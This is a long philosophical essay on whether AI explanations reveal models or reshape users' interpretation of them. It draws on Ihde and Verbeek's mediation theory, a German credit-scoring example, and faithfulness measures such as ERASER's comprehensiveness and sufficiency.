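# Technological mediation theory and AI explanations: do explanations reveal a model or reshape how users interpret it?

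## What AI explanations are and what is in dispute

An AI explanation is an account of why an AI system produced a particular output from a particular input. Explainable AI, the research field that produces these accounts, exists because many of the most accurate models are hard to understand. A bank may know that its credit-scoring model predicts defaults well, yet employ nobody who can say why one customer got a bad score. The law increasingly requires explanations. As Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens point out in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the part an AI system played in high-risk decisions about them, and credit scoring counts as high-risk.

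Researchers often judge an explanation by its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. Under this standard, an explanation is a report. The philosophers of technology Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek hold that every instrument shapes what people perceive and how they act, as well as showing its object. Applied to AI, their view suggests that an explanation reshapes how its user understands the model as well as revealing it, though whether this is true depends largely on how the claim is interpreted.

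### One refused loan, three explanations

Van den Bulck and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, on records of loan applications from 1970s Germany. For one applicant the forest gave a 70% probability of bad credit risk. The cut-off for refusal was 25%, so the applicant counts as refused. (The refusal is a research exercise, and the researchers set their cut-offs so as to have enough refusals to study.)

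One way to explain the refusal is to list feature weights. SHAP, a widely used technique, gives each feature of the application a signed number, such as +0.135, by averaging that feature's contribution to the score over all possible combinations of features. Three features got the largest numbers for this applicant. The 48-month length of the loan and a checking account holding between 0 and 200 Deutschmarks pushed toward refusal. Surprisingly, a credit history in the category "critical/other credits" pushed toward approval.

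Now suppose the lender sends no numbers, only a copy of the application form with the important boxes shaded, darker for a bigger number. Highlights like this are common for models that process text. Sun's *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes them as marking the parts of an input that mattered most to a prediction. The shading can come from the same SHAP numbers. But if the lender uses a single colour, the applicant will probably see the word "critical" in a shaded box and conclude that the credit history counted against them, when in fact it helped.

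The remaining explanation is a paragraph written by a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers gave Claude the applicant's details, average or typical values among accepted applicants, the predicted probability, and the top three features with their SHAP numbers. They asked for at most 250 words, with advice on what to do next and no mention of SHAP numbers or model internals. Claude's paragraph calls the length of the loan "the single strongest driver of the denial" and correctly says that the credit history counted in the applicant's favor. It also adds claims that are not in the list. It says the low balance "raised concerns about your ability to manage repayments over time", although a random forest has no concerns. It also tells the applicant that the most useful step would be to ask for a loan closer to 18 months, the average among approved applicants, but the three SHAP numbers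 don't establish what the forest would output for an 18-month loan.

The researchers scored this paragraph as fully faithful because every value, direction and rank in it matched the SHAP list. The score does not measure how accurately the paragraph describes the forest.

### The things that need separate names

*Model internals* are the parameters and intermediate computations by which a model turns an input into an output. In the random forest, these are the trees' branching rules and the path one applicant's data take through them. In a neural network, they are the numerical weights and the activations they produce for a given input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that researchers can inspect every weight of a network and recompute its output exactly for any input, and still not understand how the network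 works.

An *explanation method* is a procedure, such as SHAP, that takes a model and an input and produces an explanation. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that many such methods are secondary algorithms, separate from the model they explain. The *explanation* is the method's output, such as the list, the shaded form or the paragraph. An explanation that assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to the model's output, as the SHAP list does, is a *feature attribution*. The method behind the paragraph had two stages, SHAP and then Claude, and either can introduce its own errors.

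A *self-explanation* is an account of its own output that a language model writes in ordinary language. Claude's paragraph is not a self-explanation, because Claude did not score the applicant. The language models in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) did write self-explanations, since they scored the credit risk themselves, and researchers compared their explanations of particular features with SHAP plots.

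*Reasoning text*, also called chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, count it as a form of self-explanation. But there is good reason to distinguish it from an explanation written after the answer, because only reasoning text can be part of what caused the answer. Sun's notation shows this difference. If the model answers first, it draws the answer *ŷ* given the input *x*, and then draws the explanation *z* from *p*(*z* | *x*, *ŷ*). If it writes reasoning text *r* first, it draws the answer from *p*(*ŷ* | *x*, *r*).

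None of these is the *reader's interpretation*, which is what a person comes to believe about the model after seeing the explanation. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a general framework for describing how explanations come about, distinguishes the evidence an analyst takes from a system, the analyst's account, and the recipient's reading of that account. It calls the recipient's understanding "an empirical question". Readers need a convention to interpret even a bare list of numbers. In the German example a positive number counts against the applicant, but in a loan example from *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) a negative number does, such as the −0.35 assigned to a low credit score of 580.

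Agreeing on a convention would not ensure that people interpret explanations correctly. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences each, with the words coloured by importance, and asked how important one word had been "to the model" on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours were random and there was no real model, so participants only had to read the colour. Yet across the 7,500 ratings, short words were rated lower, and several other factors that should have been irrelevant also affected the ratings. People can therefore get the wrong idea even from an entirely faithful attribution, as Schuff and colleagues point out.

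### Uncovering or shaping

Most work on explanation assumes that the model contains something to find and that a good explanation finds it. The vocabulary reflects this assumption. Sun writes that explanation techniques "aim to reveal the model's rationale", and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* describes the secondary algorithm as "designed to reveal" important aspects of a model's behaviour.

The assumption is most explicit in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside trained neural networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) names the guiding belief that networks have a mechanistic description which humans can understand and careful work can uncover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and argue that networks already contain implicit explanations. They reason that a network learns regularities in its data during training, and that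 the resulting internal structure is the reason for its predictions. They call the ideal description of that structure the *ur-explanation*. On their account, an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, and matching outputs are not enough. Their sequel, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), says, "Good explanations should uncover these internal structures."

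This position could be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves only conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn. But if they are right, there is a clear sense in which an explanation can succeed or fail at revealing the model, regardless of who reads it.

The opposing claim is that explanations *mediate* interpretation, meaning that what people make of a machine-learning system depends on the form of the explanation together with their own habits and assumptions about their workplace. Benjamin, Kinkeldey and colleagues (2021) proposed this hypothesis in *Explanation Strategies as an Empirical-Analytical Lens for Socio-Technical Contextualization*, after building a map for a natural history institution that used machine learning to place research projects with similar themes near one another. They meant the map to suggest who might cooperate with whom, but staff took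 it to show "things how they really are". The researchers then explored the hypothesis in a workshop where staff laid transparent sheets over a printed grid of projects. One sheet showed the most influential words for each cluster, and a participant used it as a test of belonging, deciding that a project belonged in its cluster because "glacial" and "extinction" matched. The workshop had six participants, so it illustrates the claim more than it tests it.

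### Three readings of "reshapes"

The claim that explanations reshape how users interpret a model, rather than merely reveal the model, can mean three things, and someone who argues for one can easily end up believing another.

On the *causal reading*, explanations change what users believe and do. The applicant who reads Claude's paragraph may come back and ask for an 18-month loan, while the applicant with the shaded form may spend a year repairing a credit history that was helping their application. Researchers could test this reading by giving an explanation to some people but not others, then comparing what the two groups believe or do. A defender of uncovering can accept the causal reading, because even a perfectly accurate explanation is meant to change beliefs.

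On the *selective reading*, every explanation shows some aspects of a model and leaves out or transforms others, whether or not anyone reads it. The evidence for this would be a comparison of the explanation with the model's internals, or with other explanations of the same output, that shows what each one omits or alters. The list for the German applicant has three entries, though the forest used seventeen features. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) describe an attribution as "evidence about a model, not a transcript of it". They applied SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around a single case, to another credit model. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features but agreed only weakly on the order.

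A general argument comes close to showing that every explanation is selective, which a few examples of omission cannot do. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, observe that a complete explanation might consist of the whole model and all its training data, which no human could take in. Any explanation a human can take in must therefore be a reduction, and because there are many ways to reduce, explanations are, in their words, "almost never unique".

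The far more ambitious *constitutive reading* holds that what is explained has no determinate character apart from the practice of explaining it. Before anyone adopted some way of explaining credit decisions, there would be no fact about whether the length of the loan was the main reason for the refusal. One source of this idea is Verbeek. As *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026) summarizes his view, mediating technologies help to form both reality and the person, rather than carrying a ready-made reality to a ready-made person.

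The constitutive reading seems less strange in a case that Rost (2026) imagines in *Co-Disclosing the Computer*. A user types "To Stephanie" in a blank workspace, and a language model responds by building an email header, then a message field, then a panel for sharing a shopping list. No email program existed beforehand, so Rost describes the computer as "not pregiven but co-constituted in use". It is much less obvious that anything similar holds for a credit model that has finished its training and returned its score. Supporting the constitutive reading would require an argument that nothing about the model before it was explained makes one explanation right and another wrong. User experiments and lists of omissions would not establish this by themselves.

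Showing that explanations depend on minds would not be enough either. Mattioli and colleagues find that some explanation methods treat explanations as existing independently of people, while others treat them as mental constructions. Someone could hold that explanations are wholly human constructions and still think that the forest's computation was settled when it ran.

Saying that an explanation reshapes *rather than merely* reveals allows that it does both, whereas saying that it reshapes *instead of* revealing requires a separate argument that it reveals nothing. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) has an example in which both happen. A model rates a 22-year-old applicant a good credit risk. A flat description of the SHAP numbers names the loan amount as the most important feature, at +0.13, which a reader will easily take as a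 reason for the good rating. A narrative version makes clear that the amount counted against the applicant, which is accurate and useful to know. But it also describes the model as "looking at" the amount first, after which the applicant's age pulls the assessment back, like a loan officer slowly changing their mind. The narrative adds this sequence of events, which is not in the SHAP numbers.

Herrewijnen and colleagues write that the value of self-explanations lies "not in revealing how a model reached a conclusion" but in giving people assumptions and alternatives to weigh. This is a claim about what self-explanations are good for, although it can sound like the view that explanations reshape users' interpretations instead of revealing the model. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful self-explanation.

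## How technologies mediate perception and action according to Ihde and Verbeek

The claim that explanations reshape what people make of a model comes from a theory that philosophers first worked out for simpler devices, such as eyeglasses, thermometers and telescopes. Don Ihde, an American philosopher, began developing it in the 1970s out of phenomenology, the philosophical study of how the world appears in experience. Phenomenologists say that experience has *intentionality*, meaning that it is always directed at something. A person who sees, for example, sees a tree or a face. Ihde added that a device often stands between the person and the thing seen. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher, built on this to give a general account of *technological mediation*, the way a technology that stands between people and the world shapes their perceptions and actions.

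Ihde opposed a picture of knowledge modeled on the camera obscura, a dark box with a small hole through which light casts an image of the outside onto the far wall. In this picture, as Ihde (2003) describes it in *Postphenomenology*, the mind sits inside the box and sees only images, so it needs some guarantee that they match what is outside. But nobody inside the box could compare the two. Descartes could describe the match only by also imagining a view from outside, which Ihde calls a "cheat code". Ihde prefers to start from a living body already moving around in the world and handling things.

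An explanation's faithfulness is also a match between an image and a thing. But unlike the mind in the box, which has no direct access to the world, people who study an AI model can inspect it directly.

### Four relations

Ihde distinguishes four ways in which people relate to technologies, and has a shorthand for them. An arrow points to whatever the person's attention is directed at. A dash marks a connection that the shorthand does not describe any further, and brackets hold together things that work as a unit. (The diagrams in Verbeek (2008), in *Cyborg intentionality*, have "human" where the versions below have "I".)

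In an *embodiment relation*, a person perceives the world through a device and hardly notices the device. Someone wearing glasses, for example, looks at the street through the lenses. The shorthand is (I–technology) → world, with the glasses on the person's side of the arrow. Brey (2000), in *Technology and Embodiment in Ihde and Merleau-Ponty*, lists Ihde's other standard examples, including hearing aids, a blind man's cane and a dentist's probe. Ihde took the underlying idea from Martin Heidegger, who observed that a person hammering a nail attends to the nail and notices the hammer only when it breaks.

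In a *hermeneutic relation*, a person reads a device to learn about something else. The name comes from hermeneutics, the theory of interpreting texts. Someone indoors who reads −5 °C on a thermometer outside the window doesn't feel the cold, but they learn that it is cold because they know what the number means. The shorthand is I → (technology–world), which groups the thermometer with the world rather than with its reader. MRI scans and the beeps of metal detectors work the same way. One drawback is that a broken thermometer usually still displays a number, which looks like any other reading.

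In an *alterity relation*, the person deals with the device itself, much as they might with another being. The usual example is getting money from a cash machine, and Ihde's followers add encounters with robots. The shorthand is I → technology (–world), where the parentheses show that the rest of the world is in the background.

In a *background relation*, the device is part of the setting and nobody attends to it, as with a humming refrigerator or a heating system. FutureLearn's *What can we learn from Don Ihde?*, an article from a University of Twente course, writes this relation as human (technology/world), with no arrow.

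These categories describe relations rather than types of device, so the same device can move from one category to another. People normally look through their glasses but look at them when the lenses fog up, and they start to notice a heating system in the background when it fails in winter.

Verbeek later added relations for technologies that Ihde's list did not fit well. FutureLearn's *Verbeek's theory of technological mediation* describes three of them. *Fusion* covers implants, such as a cochlear implant, where person and device merge. *Augmentation* covers smart glasses, whose wearer sees a building through the lenses and also reads about it on a small screen. In *immersion*, the surroundings sense the person and respond. The example is a "persuasive mirror" for doctors' waiting rooms, made of a camera and a screen. The system recognises the patient's face, looks up their medical record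 and shows them how they will look in five years if they keep smoking or eating too much.

Brey found a weakness in Ihde's account of embodiment, the first item on his list. Ihde defines embodiment as perceiving through a device. This definition suits a telescope but fits a hammer less well, although a carpenter does feel the wood through it. It does not fit an example that Ihde borrows from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. A woman with a long feather in her hat keeps it clear of door frames without calculation, because she feels where it is as she feels where her hand is. She perceives nothing through the feather and is trying not to touch anything with it. Brey concludes that people also embody things in order to move and act. I think the lesson applies more widely to Ihde's scheme, which began as a theory of perception and needed a separate account of action.

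### What instruments strengthen and what they weaken

Ihde holds that a device which mediates perception always strengthens some aspects of the object perceived (*amplification*) and weakens others (*reduction*). Verbeek (2006), in *Materializing Morality*, illustrates this with an infrared camera pointed at a tree. Most of what the naked eye would see disappears from the picture, but the viewer can tell whether the tree is healthy.

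Ihde's own comparison of the Moon seen by eye and through Galileo's telescope has the same pattern, although he does not use the two terms there. To the naked eye, the Moon is small and appears among other things in the sky. Through the telescope, it looks close, and Galileo could make out mountains, but it fills a round frame and no longer appears among other things in the sky. The telescope also magnifies the motion of the Moon and of the observer's unsteady body.

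The word "always" makes this a strong claim, and Ihde supports it mostly with examples. But there is reason to believe it, because any device responds to only some things and has to put the result into a form that a person can take in. The claim doesn't settle how much a given reduction matters. Clean reading glasses, for example, reduce very little that their wearer would miss. The selective reading asserts only that explanations are selective, and an instrument can be selective without being misleading. One can judge whether it is misleading only by knowing what it leaves out and what the user wants it for.

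Anyone can compare the two views of the Moon. Ihde contrasts this with a picture that the Chandra satellite made of the pulsar in the Crab Nebula, with two jets streaming out of it. The satellite detects X-rays, and computers turn its data into a visible shape, so nobody could see the pulsar this way from a spaceship window, although the picture looks as if they could. Ihde says that reading such a picture requires knowing the "grammar" of its production, meaning how the instrument and the software made it.

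Verbeek makes the same point with radio telescopes in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (Verbeek, 2008). A radio telescope detects radiation that humans cannot see and translates it into an image. Because there is no unaided perception for the image to copy, Verbeek writes that "the mediated perception itself is the 'original'". He concludes that instruments "help to construct what is real to us".

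The argument does rule out checking a radio image's accuracy by looking at the star without the telescope. But the lack of an unaided perception doesn't imply that there is no object, or that the object had no definite character before the telescope was built. The star was sending out radio waves long before there were astronomers. Astronomers can also check one instrument against another that works differently, and discard an image caused by a fault in the receiver. If the telescope simply made its object, it would be hard to say what would count as a fault.

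### One technology, several uses

A device's role in people's lives also depends on what they take it to be. Ihde calls this *multistability*, the capacity of one technology to have several stable uses and meanings in different settings. For example, Verbeek says the developers of the telephone and the typewriter intended them as equipment for people who were hard of hearing or blind, but other users turned them into general tools for talking and writing.

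Ihde explains the idea with the Necker cube, a line drawing that looks like a cube seen from above and then from below. With some effort, a viewer can also see it as a flat picture, and Ihde suggests a six-legged insect in a six-sided cell of its web. FutureLearn concludes that what the figure really is "remains undetermined", and that technologies likewise have no essence apart from their use.

The drawing does not determine which cube it depicts, but its lines have definite lengths and angles however people see it, and they keep people from seeing it as a teapot. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Ihde's Beijing lectures describes this kind of variation using another famous picture, which people can see as a duck or a rabbit. The review notes that the viewer's perception reorganises itself without any change in the object. Multistability in this sense allows several readings,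 but some readings can still be wrong.

### Inviting and inhibiting actions

Verbeek's account of action builds on the work of the sociologists Madeleine Akrich and Bruno Latour, who compared technologies to film scripts. The script of a speed bump is that drivers should reduce their speed before they reach it, and the script of a plastic coffee cup is that people should bin it once it is empty. These scripts are figurative. Drivers slow down because the bump can damage their shock absorbers, and people throw the cup away because it would not survive repeated washing.

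Verbeek combines this with Ihde's account of perception. Just as an instrument amplifies some aspects of the world and reduces others, a technology *invites* some actions and *inhibits* others. The result may be something nobody intended. In Verbeek's example, which follows Latour, someone who wants to prepare meals quickly buys a microwave oven. Together, the person and the oven may lead to a household whose members regularly eat instant meals on their own.

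The actions a technology invites depend on how people use it, as do the perceptions it amplifies. Verbeek notes that the telephone let people keep up friendships far from where they lived, but only because they used it to communicate rather than as a hearing aid.

Verbeek's distinction between physical influence and influence through meaning makes mediation theory somewhat harder to apply to AI explanations. A speed bump slows drivers down physically, while a traffic sign slows them down because of what it means. Scripts, in Verbeek's sense, belong to physical things. An explanation of a refused loan is much more like the traffic sign, because it influences the applicant through what it tells them, and philosophers could recognise that kind of influence without mediation theory. The comparison with the speed bump is more useful when the layout also influences the applicant, for instance if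 a lender's website puts a button marked "apply for a shorter loan" next to the explanation and hides the appeal form three pages away.

### Co-constitution and directed artifacts

In *What Things Do* (2005), Verbeek argued that the person and the world, as each appears in a relation, take shape within that relation, a claim called *co-constitution*. The world people experience is "interpreted reality", and their own existence is "situated subjectivity". Verbeek thus rejects a reading that the theory so far allows, in which a device alters a ready-made person's view of a ready-made world.

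Someone who gets a fitness tracker may begin to think of a walk as a number of steps, and of themselves as 2,000 steps short of a goal. The tracker gives both the walk and the walker an aspect they would not otherwise have. Few people would dispute this. The claim that neither the person nor the world is anything definite until the relation between them is in place is much more controversial. Verbeek's formulations move between the two claims. He writes that the "world in itself" is out of reach by definition, because every attempt to grasp it turns it into a world for us, which is a claim about what people can access. He also writes that what the world *is* arises from the interplay between humans and reality. Critics have challenged this and other points. For example, Ritter (2024) objects in *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders* that the arrows in the standard schemas never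 run from the technology back to the person.

Verbeek's remaining addition is to locate intentionality partly in artifacts. In an example from Ihde, a sound recorder in a busy room picks up background noise at a volume that surprises people when they play the tape, because during the conversation they had listened only for what mattered to them. The recorder is "directed" at sound in a different way from a listener. Verbeek finds such directedness in every hermeneutic relation. Thermometers are directed at temperature, and sonograms at how objects reflect ultrasound. He therefore replaces the dash in Ihde's shorthand with a second arrow, human → (technology → world), to show that the person attends to how the device is directed at the world.

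In this sense, technological intentionality is fairly uncontroversial. It means that a device is sensitive to certain features of its surroundings, so a thermometer can have it without having wishes. But Verbeek also makes a stronger claim, which the sound recorder example does not establish. In the ultrasound paper, he argues that *moral* intentions, such as the intention to end or continue a pregnancy, belong to people and technologies in combination and do not come entirely from what designers or users had in mind.

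### The ultrasound case

Verbeek's main evidence is obstetric ultrasound. At the time of the paper, Dutch clinics offered pregnant women two routine scans. The first, between the 10th and 12th weeks, established the age of the fetus and the risk of Down's syndrome. The second, at 20 weeks, looked for defects throughout the body. It was scheduled then because more defects are visible by that point and Dutch law allowed abortion, under certain conditions, until the 24th week.

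The ultrasound scanner sends ultrasonic waves into the body and translates the echoes into a picture on a screen. Verbeek calls this a "material interpretation" because the machine's construction determines which differences between echoes appear in the picture. The parents then have to interpret the picture, so their relation to the fetus is hermeneutic. This step is conceptual analysis that redescribes familiar facts in Ihde's terms, and the physics is not in dispute.

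Two features of the picture are good examples of amplification and reduction. By Verbeek's figures, a fetus of 11 weeks is about 8.5 cm long and weighs 30 grams, yet on the screen it looks as large as a newborn baby. The picture also leaves out the mother. Verbeek quotes the researcher Margarete Sandelowski, who wrote that the fetus appears "as if it were floating free in space". Both observations are about the display, and anyone with a scan and a ruler could check them.

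Verbeek concludes from these features that ultrasound presents the fetus as a separate person who is not yet born. The scan can reveal the sex, so parents may already use a name, and many put the printout in the album as "baby's first picture". His conclusion relies on earlier studies of pregnancy and imaging, which report that people increasingly treat the fetus as a person or a baby. He has no data of his own and doesn't compare parents who had a scan with parents who did not. The enlarged, isolated image plausibly contributes to the change, but parents named unborn children before scanners existed, and Verbeek doesn't show how much of the change is due to the image.

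Ultrasound also presents the fetus as a patient. Software in the scanner helps the obstetrician measure it, and the thickness of the fold at the back of the neck indicates the risk of Down's syndrome. The fetus thus appears as a set of medical values, some of them worrying. Verbeek adds that once doctors can detect a congenital defect before birth, people come to see it as preventable suffering. Unlike the measurements, this claim is an interpretation, and a reasonable one given that the scan takes place while abortion is still legal.

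The family also changes, according to the studies Verbeek cites. The mother loses her privileged knowledge of the fetus to professionals, and people begin to regard her as its environment, possibly a harmful one that needs watching. But both parents may feel closer to the child. Fathers feel more involved, and they find it easier to get a few hours off work for a scan than for a visit to the midwife, because a scan is a medical appointment.

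Verbeek puts the most weight on the last step, in which the parents become people who must decide about the life of their unborn child. His argument here is largely conceptual, and it is strong. Once a test is available, declining it is also a choice, and a conspicuous one in a country where nearly everyone accepts the scan. Even a couple who want the first scan only for the due date will find it difficult not to study the practitioner's face while the neck fold is on the screen. According to Verbeek, the technology may encourage abortion by revealing a defect, or discourage it by making the fetus look like a baby.

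There is little evidence of how the scans affect what parents do. The neck measurement only estimates the risk of Down's syndrome, and certainty requires amniocentesis, which Verbeek says causes a miscarriage in about 1 in 250 cases. He infers that many parents care more about ruling out Down's syndrome than about the danger of losing a healthy child, but he does not report how many choose the procedure or why. He also says that the 20-week scan appears to have increased abortions for less severe defects such as a harelip. An earlier version of the paper, Verbeek's *The Technological Mediation of Morality*, gives the source as an article in the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* of 11 December 2006. A single newspaper report is weak evidence, especially for a causal claim.

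It is also hard to tell what exactly does the mediating. Clinics usually combined the neck measurement with a blood test. A blood test produces no image of the fetus, but it too can produce a risk figure, and a couple who receive that figure have to decide what to do. So the image seems to matter for the bond between parents and fetus, while the parents' role as decision-makers comes at least as much from the screening programme and the abortion law. Verbeek acknowledges that some of the effects come from how clinics organise the scans, but the statement "ultrasound constitutes the parents as decision-makers" is still misleadingly brief.

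### Is there always a human behind it?

If intentions belong to people and devices together, it is unclear who is responsible for the outcome. Aaron Smith, quoted by Verbeek, objected in 2003 that in complicated cases the human "prime mover", the person from whom the action ultimately comes, is "concealed and difficult to find, but it is always there". In the ultrasound case, the prime movers are not very hard to find. Engineers wrote the measuring software, health officials chose the 20th week, and parliament set the limit at 24 weeks.

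Verbeek replies that anyone who insists on a human prime mover is not taking the moral importance of technology seriously. Parents who come to an ultrasound scan for an exciting first look at their child may leave with a decision they never asked to make. They form an intention to continue or end the pregnancy only because of the scan, and no engineer or official had that intention for them.

The reply is right that the parents' intention depends on the scanner, but Smith could agree and still hold that the intention is theirs. A letter from an old friend may cause someone to move to Portugal, but we would not usually say that the intention to move belongs partly to the letter. Verbeek also gains little from the fact that the outcome goes beyond what the designers planned, since people often bring about things they did not plan. Designers still influence moral decisions, whether they mean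 to or not, and should try to foresee how. Verbeek draws this practical conclusion in *Materializing Morality*, and one can accept it without giving up the prime mover.

### Reading an explanation of a model

A designed AI explanation, such as the list of SHAP numbers for the German loan applicant, fits the hermeneutic schema well, as I → (explanation–model). The applicant reads the list to learn about the forest that scored the application. As with a thermometer, they must know how to read it. Without Ihde's "grammar", which here includes the convention for plus and minus signs, the list is useless or misleading.

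Amplification and reduction carry over too. The form shaded in a single colour amplifies which entries mattered and drops their signs.

Unlike the weather that a thermometer measures, the random forest that SHAP explains is itself a representation. It turns an applicant's details into an estimate of credit risk, just as a diagnostic model turns a patient's measurements into an estimate of disease. A loan officer who uses the score without an explanation is already in a hermeneutic relation, I → (model–applicant). An explanation adds a second representation, I → (explanation–(model–applicant)). The forest and SHAP each have their own directedness in Verbeek's modest sense. The forest responds only to the features on the form, and SHAP responds to how the forest's score varies with those features.

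This makes it easy to mistake what an explanation is about. "The low balance pushed toward refusal" describes the forest, but a loan officer may well take it as a claim about the applicant, that someone with so little in the bank will struggle to repay. The forest could be wrong about that even if the explanation is entirely faithful.

An explanation of a large model is partly like a radio telescope image. Nobody can directly observe how the model reaches its output, so the explanation is not a copy of something people could see without it. But a model is far easier to experiment on than a star. The lender can change the loan from 48 months to 18, run the forest again and see whether the applicant would still be refused.

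All this assumes that somebody designed the explanation and that it does not change while the user reads it. When a chatbot answers questions about its own output, users talk to it as well as read its explanations, so the alterity relation also applies.

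## How the faithfulness of an explanation is defined and measured

An explanation that misdescribes a model can look just as convincing as an accurate one, so checking an explanation requires a test that doesn't depend on how convincing it looks. Researchers have proposed many such tests, and they mostly agree on what faithfulness means in ordinary language, but they agree much less on how to measure it.

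### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) has most shaped how researchers now use the term "faithfulness". They separate faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans. They took both ideas from earlier work and objected that researchers kept conflating them. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) still use their definition of faithfulness and call it widely adopted.

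An explanation can be faithful without being convincing, or the reverse. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote for a set of decisions learns to write what a person would say about a decision, which may have little to do with how the model made it. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. They think this may be the worst case. An explanation that made no sense would at least put the judge on guard.

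They conclude that people's opinions of an explanation should play no part in measuring its faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. This argument is slightly overstated, since researchers sometimes build test cases where they know the right answer. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes checks that use artificial data with a known pattern. Even then, somebody has to confirm that the model learned the intended pattern and not another.

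Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating users' success at a task as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with sensible-looking highlights and rejecting the others, but the highlights would never accurately explain how the system reached its answer.

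Finally, they argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation only approximates the model, so it will be wrong for some inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". In effect, they accept the selective reading and ask how much an explanation still gets right.

### Deleting what the explanation names

If certain features really drove an output, taking them away should change it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that process text, turned this idea into two measures. Let *m* be the model's score for the output it originally gave, *x* the full input, and *R* the features that the explanation names. Then:

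*comprehensiveness* = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *R*)

*sufficiency* = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*R* alone)

Suppose a credit model gives an applicant a 0.90 probability of being a bad risk, and the explanation cites the length of the loan and the low account balance. Removing those two features lowers the probability to 0.30, while keeping only those two lowers it to 0.80. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10.

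High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the named features greatly reduced the model's confidence. Confusingly, low sufficiency is also good, because it means those features alone were nearly enough to produce the original score. Comprehensiveness can even be negative if the model becomes more confident without the features, which would be strange if they were the reasons for its output.

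The two measures can conflict in simple cases. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has a long loan *or* a low balance, and an applicant has both. An explanation that includes only the long loan gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0, since the long loan alone would have led to a refusal. But its comprehensiveness is also 0, which is bad, because the low balance would have led to a refusal even without the long loan. If the model instead refuses only people who have a long loan *and* a low balance, the same explanation gets high comprehensiveness and poor sufficiency.

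Faithfulness scores also depend on an explanation's length. An explanation that named all seventeen features of the German loan application would have perfect sufficiency, and removing them all would probably eliminate most of the model's confidence, but nobody would learn anything from it. Scores should therefore be compared only between explanations of the same length. For each collection of texts, DeYoung and colleagues set the length to the average number of words that human annotators had marked as evidence. They also averaged the scores over several lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%, and reported the scores of random rankings for reference.

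DeYoung and colleagues found that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. On movie reviews, they compared LIME with attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each word. Attention agreed better with the words that people had marked, scoring 0.42 against 0.28 for LIME, out of a possible 1. But LIME was better at finding the words the model relied on, as measured by comprehensiveness, scoring 0.19 against 0.13 for attention and 0.06 for random rankings. They still called the best way to measure faithfulness "an open question".

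### What goes in the gap

Removing a feature is difficult because most models need a value for every feature. A lender can't give the random forest an application with no loan length, so "removing" the length means replacing it with another value. Hase and Bansal (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that variables in a table can never take on meaningless values. Zero months, for example, means a very short loan, not a loan of unknown length. The average length is a more natural choice, but combined with this applicant's very large loan amount, it may describe an application that no bank has ever received. The model then has to score an input unlike any it was trained on, which researchers call an *out-of-distribution* input.

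Why this matters is less obvious. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject one argument, that nobody can tell whether the score fell because the model lost information or because the input was odd. They say that, for a given trained model, the score unambiguously changed because someone replaced the features.

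Hase and colleagues object that some explanations are *socially misaligned*, meaning that they convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect. Suppose developers train a language model to judge whether single words are positive or negative, then measure a word's importance by replacing it with a blank marker and seeing how the model's score changes. The marker never appeared in that training, so the model's score for it depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers the model started from. People who hear that a word was "important" expect to learn how the model uses evidence it learned from data, but the number they get partly reflects chance. Hase and colleagues say that the scores used to evaluate explanations have the same fault.

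Their remedy is to also train the model on inputs with most of the words removed, so that its training data includes inputs with gaps. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. It's a good solution for a developer, but an auditor of a finished model can't use it, since retraining would produce a different model from the one being audited.

The choice of replacement can also decide which explanation wins. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved this for models as simple as a weighted sum. Suppose feature A has weight 2 and value 1, and feature B has weight 1 and value 5. Setting A to zero lowers the score by 2 and setting B to zero lowers it by 5, so an explanation should rank B first. But if the tester adds 0.5 to a feature instead of zeroing it, A changes the score by 1 and B by only 0.5, and the explanation should rank A first.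 (Many attribution methods rely on a replacement value of their own, so their numbers vary with it too.)

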